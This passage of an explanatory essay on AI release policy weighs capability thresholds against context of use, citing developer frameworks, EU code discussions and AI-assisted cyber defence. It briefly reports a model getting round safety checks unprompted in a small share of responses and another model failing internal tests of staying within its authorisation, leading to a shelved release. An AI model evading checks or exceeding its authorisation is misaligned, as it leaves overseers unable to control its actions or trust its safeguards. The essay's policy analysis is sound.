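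This is a marginal-risk argument with one of Anthropic's own models as the baseline. It depends on the filters continuing to work, but it does not require the model to be harmless or all its users to be honest.

In assessing propensity, Anthropic found that the model got round safety checks without being asked to in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored internally. A rate of 0.01% is low, but it would still mean 1,000 cases in ten million responses. Anthropic released both versions anyway, so it evidently considered the remaining risk acceptable.

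A propensity can also stop a release. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already raised concerns under OpenAI's framework before release. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber security. OpenAI's 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards at every stage of training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting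 the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

OpenAI had good reason to revise rules it wrote before it had such a model. But a threshold gives outsiders much less assurance if the developer can change the requirements just as a model approaches it.

### Whether capability or context should come first

Rules start with capability partly because evaluators can test it before release. Intent is harder to assess because evaluators don't know who most future users will be, and some users will lie about their purpose. Intent can also change quickly, whereas a model that anyone can download keeps its capabilities permanently. If a model is too weak to contribute to severe harm, nobody needs to estimate intent. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025, when it reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe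 risks in areas such as biology and cyber security. The argument is strong, but developers can no longer use it once their models are capable enough to contribute to severe harm.

The main objection to judging models by capability alone is that it would rule out useful ones. CSIS gives several examples of defenders using the skills that attackers want. AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A ban on every model with strong hacking skills would have taken these tools from defenders, while attackers could have kept using models they had already downloaded.

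In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft of the code, Hugging Face criticised an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach". It also warned that concentrating on a few categories of risk could take resources from risks with better recent evidence. Hugging Face hosts models for download, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model supports its criticism of the model-level approach.

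Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that the thresholds trigger safeguards and further assessment, and rarely amount to a ban. Google considers how widely it will release a model before deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and the final EU code lists users' motives and a model's surroundings among the sources of risk. Safeguards still hinder defenders, as when Fable blocks legitimate security work, but vetted access can reduce that problem. Safeguards and vetted access do little for a model whose weights are public, because its developer can't control who uses it or keep its safeguards in place. Capability therefore has to count for more in the decision to publish the weights.

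Those who favour context can point out that real use reveals things laboratory tests miss. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the European Commission's AI Office discussed with signatories in July how information from real use could complement pre-release tests. OpenAI also treats experience from past releases as important evidence, but adds that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

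A developer can wait longer for such evidence if it can correct its mistakes. If it underestimates how many fraudsters will use its model, it can ban their accounts and tighten its filters after the first cases, although some victims will already have lost their savings. But the first case may be catastrophic if the developer underestimates how many people will use the model to try to start an epidemic.
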